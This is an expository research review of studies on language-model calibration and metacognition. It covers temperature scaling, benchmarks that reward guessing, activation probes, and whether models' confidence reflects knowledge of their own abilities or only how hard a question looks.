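The researchers compared this with temperature scaling, a correction that makes a model's probabilities less extreme without changing their order. For example, if two options have probabilities of 90% and 10%, their ratio is 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of that ratio, giving 3 to 1, so the probabilities become 75% and 25%. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest calibration error on a sample of questions with known answers.

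| Model | Same sets: original | Scaled | Trained | New set: original | Scaled | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

The training lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for every model without making any of them less accurate. On the new set, the training did clearly better than temperature scaling for Olmo and Mistral, about equally well for Llama, and slightly worse for Vicuna. For Llama, it removed 88% of the calibration error on the familiar sets but only 43% on the new one.

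A stronger version of the training also taught the models to predict the text of the questions. It raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83% on the familiar sets but only from 78% to 80% on the new one, and it left the calibration error higher than the simpler version did. Most of the gain was therefore specific to the kinds of questions the model had trained on. The new set was also multiple-choice, so the results don't show whether either version would improve written confidence ratings or confidence in longer answers.

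The remedy's success doesn't confirm that preference collapse caused the problem, because training on correct answers could improve calibration whatever had damaged it. A direct test would change the preference training to prevent the collapse, then check whether calibration stayed good. The four models may not be typical, because Xiao and colleagues chose them for their poor calibration. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was already fairly well calibrated in their tests.

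### Tests that reward guessing

Another explanation is that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. On most of them, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who want high scores therefore end up with models that guess. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, used right-or-wrong grading. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains invented facts.

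They propose that each test question state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" nothing, but a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering would then be

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering raises the model's expected score only if *p*, its chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper mistakenly gives 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right would gain 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance would lose 0.2.

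Kalai and colleagues support their account with proofs, not training experiments. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the research, co-author Vempala calls it "entirely theoretical".

The account also explains guessing better than it explains high confidence ratings. A right-or-wrong test gives an answer the same mark whether the model adds "30% sure" or "95% sure". Models might learn a confident style along with the habit of guessing, but that is a further assumption.

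*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with an added reward for saying "I don't know". For example, if a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, the model would score best by answering only when its chance of being right was above 30%. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

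This supports the claim that rewards affect how often a model guesses, but it doesn't show that existing tests caused the guessing in today's models. A model that abstains more often also may not give better confidence ratings for the questions it still answers.

### How training changes the value of confidence before and after reasoning

Training methods can also affect when confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same math problems. The first learned to copy a larger model's correct solutions. The second learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the right final answer. The third learned through on-policy distillation, writing its own solutions and learning from the probabilities that the larger model gave to each token.

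The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model's probabilities favored a few possible next tokens. Before reasoning, they measured this only for the first token of the solution and tested whether it was higher on problems that the version later solved. After reasoning, they averaged it over each complete solution. They then compared a majority vote among many solutions with a vote among only the most confident 10%.

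| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Copied solutions | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning was misleading. An AUROC of 0.32 means that it was usually more confident about problems it would fail than about problems it would solve. But its confidence after reasoning was the most useful of all, since choosing the most confident solutions raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The same selection lowered accuracy by about 5 points for the other two trained versions.

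The same training can therefore worsen one confidence signal and improve another. Right-or-wrong rewards, which Kalai and colleagues criticize, produced the best signal after reasoning.

However, one of these measurements compares easy problems with hard ones, while the other compares several solutions to the same problem. The first token is also a poor basis for judging difficulty, because a model may start nearly every solution with the same word. The largest gain from choosing confident solutions, from 29.3% to 40.7%, was on the 2025 edition of a 30-problem math competition, so it amounts to only three or four more right answers. None of the three versions had to state its confidence.

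### Reading confidence from inside the model

Models may contain better information about their answers than they state. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) was an early study of this possibility and introduced P(True). Kalai and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a model's replies and its internal activations can both help predict whether it is right.

P(True) is still a response to a question, and training can change it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the ECE of P(True) from 0.02 to 0.58 for Gemma 3 4B. P(True) therefore can't be a direct reading of an inner estimate that stays the same while the model's wording changes.

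A probe uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text, rather than the model's reply. In the study that compared ratings before and after answering, Kale recorded these activations just before each of the five open models wrote its confidence rating. He reduced each list to 128 numbers and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the answer was right. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

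Kale used 60% of the questions to train the probes and choose the best layer, and the rest to test them. The table shows how much the best probes improved on the models' stated ratings. A negative change in ECE and a positive change in AUROC are improvements.

| Subject | ECE, before answering | ECE, after answering | AUROC, before answering | AUROC, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | −0.18 | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
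| Logic | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.07 |

The probes did better in every comparison, though only slightly in mathematics before the model answered. Once it had answered, their average AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76 on facts, from 0.63 to 0.72 on logic and from 0.63 to 0.67 on mathematics. This is further evidence that answering adds information about whether the answer is right.

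The fall in ECE is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may seem. A probe is trained on more than a thousand answers marked as right or wrong, so it learns how often the model is right on that kind of question. The model gets no such feedback before it states its confidence. A probe that ignored the activations and always gave the average success rate would have an ECE close to zero. A fairer comparison would use the same marked answers to correct the model's stated ratings, for example with Platt scaling.

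This objection doesn't apply to AUROC, because knowing the average success rate doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The gains of 0.05 to 0.15 therefore show that the activations contain useful information that is missing from the ratings. The probes would still miss many mistakes in mathematics, where their average AUROC was 0.67.

The probes usually worked best in the middle layers, and their calibration often got worse near the output. The model may have the information halfway through its processing and then fail to use it in its reply, or the later layers may store the same information in a form that a simple probe can't read. Kale also tried more complex probes, which had higher calibration errors, probably because they fitted the training examples too closely.

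### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe is trained on labels that mark each answer as right or wrong, so it can learn connections that are absent from the model. Suppose a model usually gets opera questions wrong, and its activations show when a question is about opera. With enough labeled examples, a probe will learn to predict errors from the topic, even if nothing in the model links opera with being wrong. In that case, the probe's success wouldn't show that the model had an internal signal of doubt that its stated confidence left out.

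To get some of the benefit of answering without having the model write an answer, Kale trained another predictor that used the activations from before the answer to estimate the probe's output after it. This recovered a good part of the improvement. On facts, for example, the AUROC was 0.70 for the ordinary probe before answering, 0.73 for the new predictor and 0.76 for the probe after answering.

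That is 58% of the possible gain, and the same calculation gives 72% for logic and 53% for mathematics. The paper reports 66%, 59% and 32%, in the same order. Its figures may be averages of shares calculated separately for each model, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

With 500 training examples, the new predictor had an average ECE of 0.19 on other questions from the same set and 0.27 on a different set in the same subject. Both were better than the average ECE of the models' own ratings before answering, which was about 0.35. With only 25 examples, the predictor's ECE on a different set was 0.40, worse than that of the models' own ratings.

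Results were inconsistent when the new predictor was trained on one subject, such as facts, and tested on another, such as mathematics. It didn't reliably beat an ordinary probe trained on activations from before the answer. Kale concludes that the models don't appear to have a universal confidence signal. This fits the opera example, since a clue that identifies hard trivia questions may be useless for equations. But a shared signal could still exist, because a predictor trained on one subject could miss it by relying on clues specific to that subject.

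Changing the signal would test more directly whether a model uses it. Researchers could shift the activations in the direction that the probe associates with being right, while keeping the question and answer the same. If the model then stated higher confidence, the signal would have some influence on its ratings. They would also need to make equally large changes in random directions, because any disturbance might affect the rating. Kale's study only reads the activations, so it shows that information about correctness is present but not that the model uses it when stating its confidence.

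## Whether models judge themselves or only the question

A model's 40% confidence in its answer about an opera may reflect its own weakness on opera, or only how hard the question looks. Either would help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so researchers compare models to separate the two. If a model's confidence reflects its own ability, it should predict that model's successes better than another model's confidence does.

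Suppose Claude gets 80% of opera questions and 40% of chemistry questions right, and Gemini does the reverse (invented figures). If each model judged its own ability, Claude would be more confident about opera and Gemini about chemistry. If both judged only how hard such questions are for language models in general, both might state 60% confidence every time. Neither would be overconfident over equal numbers of opera and chemistry questions, but their ratings wouldn't help anyone decide which model to ask.

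### Twenty models say whether they can answer

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, made this comparison with 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no significant evidence of individuated metacognition, by which they mean a model's ability to judge its chances on a particular question, in a way specific to that model and without trying to answer.

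Each question had an essential part and some extra help, such as a background passage. In the prospective version, the model received only the essential part and had to judge whether it could answer correctly without the help. In the counterfactual version, the model received both parts, was told that it had answered correctly with the help, and had to judge whether it could have done so without it. The model replied yes or no with a brief reason, at temperature zero.

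The researchers assumed that a model says yes when its hidden confidence is above its own threshold and no when it is below. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but one says yes to the easiest 80 and the other to the easiest 40. They disagree on 40 questions, even though their hidden confidence is perfectly correlated. The researchers then used factor analysis to estimate how much of the variation in hidden confidence a few shared scales could explain. These are the results for the prospective judgments.

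| Question set | Questions | Help withheld | Largest scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 1,000 | Wikipedia passage | 55% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 1,000 | Answer options | 48% | 17% |
| LegalBench (contracts) | 1,000 | Formal definition | 36% | 31% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 500 | Worked solution | 25% | 12% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 1,000 | Worked solution | 36% | 21% |
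| SciCode (scientific programming) | 421 | Scientific background | 37% | 18% |

Moran and Whiting conclude that on the first three sets, models judge the same questions to be hard and differ mainly in how easy a question must look before they say yes. The evidence is weaker for LegalBench, where the second scale explained almost as much as the largest. The researchers suspect that part of the second scale is an artifact, because models that nearly always give the same reply make the estimates noisy. Moran and Whiting treat the results on the mathematics and programming sets as exploratory because the data didn't fit the method's assumptions.

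Models that were more willing to say yes on one set also tended to be more willing on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. The Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. These results suggest that models differ in their general level of confidence, as they did on LifeEval.

But models also tend to succeed on the same questions, so a shared scale doesn't prove that they lack self-knowledge. On SQuAD, one scale explained about 68% of the variation in success, so even models with perfect self-knowledge would often have agreed.

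### Predicting which of two models will succeed

The more direct test takes two models, A and B, and asks whether A tends to do better than B on the questions where A is the more confident of the two. Let *p* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *c* be 1 for "yes, I can answer this" and 0 for "no". The covariance between the two differences is

cov(*p*A − *p*B, *c*A − *c*B) = [cov(*p*A, *c*A) + cov(*p*B, *c*B)] − [cov(*p*A, *c*B) + cov(*p*B, *c*A)]

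The left bracket measures how well each model's confidence follows its own success, and the right bracket measures how well it follows the other model's success. If the brackets are equal, the result is zero, however well each model separates easy questions from hard ones.

Moran and Whiting used a related measure, Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. In the prospective version, it averaged 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. They then shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each judgment with its result, which removes the right bracket. This raised the average significantly on every set except MATH. Each model's confidence therefore tracked the other models' success almost as well as its own.

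The small advantage that remained could come from differences in overall accuracy. Suppose B fails every question and its judgment is always no. The differences between the models are then just A's own results and judgments, so A can appear to have self-knowledge even if its judgments only track how hard the questions are in general. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, the advantage disappeared on every set except MATH.

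On MATH, the advantage came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, which had a median tau of 0.129. When asked whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models often solved it first and based their reply on the result. The researchers identified such replies with a simple rule based on signs such as equations, numbered steps and a length of more than 120 words. They checked a sample by hand but had no independent labels.

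They add that pairs of reasoning models should show no advantage if both are calculating rather than introspecting, and these pairs showed no significant advantage. That expectation isn't obvious, because if two models attempt the same problem and only one gets stuck, the stuck one should still be less confident. The pairs may have shown no significant advantage because both models usually succeeded or failed together.

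### One model against the consensus

The researchers also tested whether other models' judgments could replace a model's own. For each set, they picked one or two models with typical accuracy and confidence, asked them the prospective question 20 times at a higher temperature, and used the share of yes replies as a confidence rating. They compared this rating with the average of all the models' single replies and with a simple statistical model that used features of the question and of the model's written reasons, such as length and words like "maybe" or "stuck". All values are AUROCs for predicting whether the chosen model would be right.

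| Question set | Model | Its own replies | All models' replies | Text features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

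The consensus across models did about as well as the model's own replies, or better, in every comparison. This fits the idea that models share a sense of which questions are difficult, but averaging over different models also cancels out their individual mistakes. The consensus could therefore do better even if each model had some self-knowledge. Comparing a model's 20 replies with 20 replies from one other model would have been fairer.

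The text features did better in four of the seven rows, so the models' written reasons sometimes contained information that their yes-or-no replies left out. The statistical model had the advantage of training on answers marked right or wrong, and some of its information came from the question. On LegalBench, features of the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.66.

In another analysis, Moran and Whiting scored each question on the main scale of confidence and the main scale of success. On SQuAD, the correlation between the two scores fell from 0.59 to 0.23 when the researchers left out questions on which more than 90% or fewer than 10% of the models succeeded or said yes. On Omni-MATH it fell from 0.43 to 0.08, but on the counterfactual version of MATH it hardly changed, from 0.36 to 0.34. Moran and Whiting conclude that the shared sense of difficulty is reliable mostly on questions that nearly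 all models can answer or nearly none can. But leaving out the easiest and hardest questions would weaken almost any correlation of this kind.

### What the study leaves open about judgments after answering

The counterfactual question comes after an attempt, but it is about a different attempt that the model never made. The prompt states that the model was right but doesn't include its answer. The study therefore can't show how well a model judges an answer it has just given.

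Its definition of self-knowledge also excludes that case, because it covers only judgments made without trying the task. A student who checks her finished proof and finds a gap has learned something about her own work, but under this definition that wouldn't be self-knowledge. The definition suits a developer choosing which model to send a question to before any has answered. It is too narrow for confidence after answering, which is useful because the model has tried the task.

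The yes-or-no format also loses information. A model that is 55% confident gives the same reply as one that is certain. Michael and colleagues could distinguish models' sensitivity to difficulty on LifeEval only because the models gave percentages. A model might have private information that is too slight to turn a yes into a no. Moran and Whiting chose this format because models use percentage scales differently, and they acknowledge that a single reply at temperature zero may reflect only a marginal preference.

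### Whether models and people doubt the same questions

If a model's confidence mostly reflects how hard a question looks, the same questions might also look hard to people. In three of the Carnegie Mellon studies, Cash and colleagues averaged confidence and success for each question and correlated these averages between groups.

| Task | Compared | Confidence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People and ChatGPT | 0.88 | 0.87 |
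| | People and Gemini | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT and Gemini | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Trivia | People and each model | 0.17 to 0.46 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| | Pairs of models | 0.29 to 0.64 | 0.13 to 0.82 |
| University | People and each model | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| | Pairs of models | 0.26 to 0.83 | 0.45 to 0.69 |

People and ChatGPT were confident about nearly the same sketches, but their confidence on the trivia questions correlated at only 0.17. Sonnet's confidence correlated more closely with people's, at 0.46, and most pairs of models correlated significantly with each other. These figures are imprecise because there were only 22 questions. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's correlation with people runs from about 0.05 to 0.74.

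Cash and colleagues interpret high correlations between people's and models' confidence as signs of similar metacognition, and low ones as signs of different processes. But confidence mostly agreed when people and models succeeded on the same items. People and ChatGPT recognized the same sketches, so their confidence would have agreed whether each was judging itself or only the drawing. In the trivia task, people and models answered different questions correctly and were also confident about different ones.

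People's confidence on the trivia questions differed from the models', but it wasn't a better guide to their own success. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. A test of self-knowledge would have to check whether ChatGPT's confidence predicted ChatGPT's success better than Gemini's or people's confidence did. The article's main text reports no such comparison.

### Missing experience cues

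Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts*, argue that chatbots can judge the question but can't sense how answering it went. They use Koriat's division of cues into intrinsic, extrinsic and experience cues. A chatbot can learn intrinsic cues from its training text, for example that long anagrams are harder than short ones, and may do so better than people. It might also use some extrinsic cues, such as a word limit. But it has no feelings of ease or effort, so it lacks experience cues.

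These feelings also help people catch mistakes. An analyst who opens a dataset in which every participant gave the same answer senses that something is wrong before working out what. Cash and Oppenheimer expect a chatbot to miss the problem. Experts benefit most from these feelings, because they expect familiar tasks to feel easy and notice when one doesn't.

If this argument is right, chatbots should judge their confidence relatively well when the uncertainty is about the world, as with a football game, and worse when it is about their own knowledge. Answering first should also improve their judgments less than it improves people's, because how a task felt matters more to judgments made after it than to those made before.

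There is little evidence for the first consequence. Chatbots' confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people's did in the football and Oscars forecasting studies, but results were more mixed on the other tasks. Cash and colleagues call this pattern highly speculative, partly because they ran the forecasting studies first, with older models.

For the second, Cash and Oppenheimer cite the sketch task, on which people's estimates became more accurate and the chatbots' became less accurate. Because they already had those results, the trivia and university tasks were a better test. Haiku's estimates improved on both, but apparently not because they tracked how well each chat had gone.

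A model may show signs of effort even if it has no feelings of effort. In a footnote, Cash and Oppenheimer allow that a chatbot might take longer to process some information, but they see no reason why the delay would be linked to worse performance. Later studies give a reason to expect this. In Moran and Whiting's study, models that reasoned longer about whether they could answer a question tended to fail more often, most clearly in mathematics. In Hathidara's study of agents, the number of steps and the length of the output were good predictors of success. Such signs could partly substitute for experience cues, and a model can find them in its own text without feeling anything.

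In Kale's study, Claude's confidence separated its correct mathematics answers from its incorrect ones much better after answering than before. This counts against the strongest form of the argument, that answering gives a model no new information. It fits a weaker form, in which a model gains information only from what it has written down. The short answers in the Carnegie Mellon studies left the models little to check.

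### Repeating how people express certainty

Another explanation is that models repeat the ways people express certainty in the training text. Cash and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. It is compatible with missing experience cues, since a model without information about how a task went could base its confidence rating on patterns in that text instead. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a broader view, that everything that looks like metacognition in a language model is a by-product of copying complex patterns of human behavior.

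Imitation of human writing would explain why a model's confidence could rise after answering even though it had learned nothing about how well it did. People seldom publish an answer and then give it a 40% chance of being right, so text that follows an answer may tend to sound confident.

But people in the same experiments lowered their estimated totals after answering, while most of the models raised theirs, so those models weren't imitating people. Haiku also lowered its estimates, but its confidence on individual trivia questions correlated with people's at only 0.19, so there is little sign that it was copying their doubts about particular questions.

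Imitation of a confident tone also can't explain the gain on mathematics, because a model that copied only the tone would express equal confidence in its right and wrong solutions. The model could instead have copied something more useful, such as the way people express doubt about a solution that contains a contradiction. If so, it would be hard to tell from the ratings alone whether the model was imitating people or assessing itself. The imitation explanation must specify more exactly which human text the model copies before an experiment could refute it.

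### Games that require a model to use its confidence

A model's stated confidence ratings are poor evidence that it is judging itself rather than imitating people, since its training text contains many examples of people describing their doubts. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore borrows from research on animals, which can't describe their doubts but can decline a test they expect to fail.

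In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximize the team's score. It has already seen how the teammate did on similar questions. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should keep the questions it would get right and give the others to the teammate. Ackerman had tested each model on the questions beforehand, so he could check whether it did this.

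He used science questions and factual questions, both with and without answer options. To rule out judgments based only on how a question looks, he controlled for features such as its topic, its length and, for the science questions, how hard people rated it. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still showed a weak tendency to keep the questions they could answer rather than delegate them. Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation between earlier success and the decision to answer was 0.3, and few models showed the ability on all four sets. The decisions correlated more strongly with the models' token probabilities, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record,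 so the game may underestimate their ability to tell which questions they could answer.

In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it answered earlier, but not its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. To avoid repeating that answer, the model has to anticipate what it would have said. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this game with how often they changed them when told that their response had been lost in transmission. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, and for the GPT models, none of the other explanations he tested could account for the difference.

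These results seem to contradict Moran and Whiting's, but the two studies controlled for different things. Ackerman's main controls didn't include how other models did on the same questions. A question can be hard for all language models without looking hard to people, and a model that could detect such questions would do well in the Delegate Game even if it had no information specific to itself. His results are therefore good evidence that models can act on some signal of how likely they are to answer correctly, but weaker evidence that the signal is specific to each model.

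### Private information about facts

Some researchers use the word metacognition only for privileged access, according to *Beyond Confidence* (2026). This is a model's ability to use information about itself that outsiders, including other models, lack. Steyvers and Peters find the wider evidence on models' self-assessment mixed, which they attribute partly to differences in method. They cite work by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behavior better than another model's. They also warn that models confuse their own beliefs with other people's more than humans do, which would make it harder for a model to distinguish "I don't know this" from "people don't know this".

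*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a similar advantage in models' explanations of their answers. In every model family tested, a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answers. But the information a model has about what it tends to answer may not indicate whether the answer is right.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used probes to test whether a model has private information about its own correctness. They gave the same questions to several models and trained probes to predict whether one of them, the target, would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations, and the others used other models' activations. The main targets were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

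Across all questions, a model's own activations were generally no better than another model's at predicting whether it would answer correctly. Gemma's activations were slightly better at predicting its own success on factual questions, but they were also the best at predicting the other models' success, so they may simply have represented the questions better. Two models typically both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so signs that one would succeed usually predicted the other's success too.

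The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the target's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and question set. In mathematics, they still had no advantage. This makes sense if each model remembers different facts, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem.

The advantage was small. When the comparison included the larger Qwen3 32B, using Gemma's own activations raised the AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.034. The paper also gives this gain as 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, so the full distance was about 0.50. The best outside probe therefore had an AUROC of about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53, both hardly better than guessing.

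Choosing questions on which models disagree also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage, because signs that the other model will succeed now point the wrong way. This may exaggerate the advantage of probing a model's own activations, but that advantage wouldn't arise unless those activations contained some information about that model's success.

These probes used activations from before the answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) included the answers as well. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's responses to MMLU questions were right. Qwen's predictions were more accurate, which the paper attributes to its greater knowledge of the correct answers. Being the stronger model mattered more than having written the response. In another comparison, Qwen and Llama were about equally good at predicting either model's success.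 Once an answer is written, another model can apparently judge it about as well as the model that wrote it, or better if it knows more about the subject.
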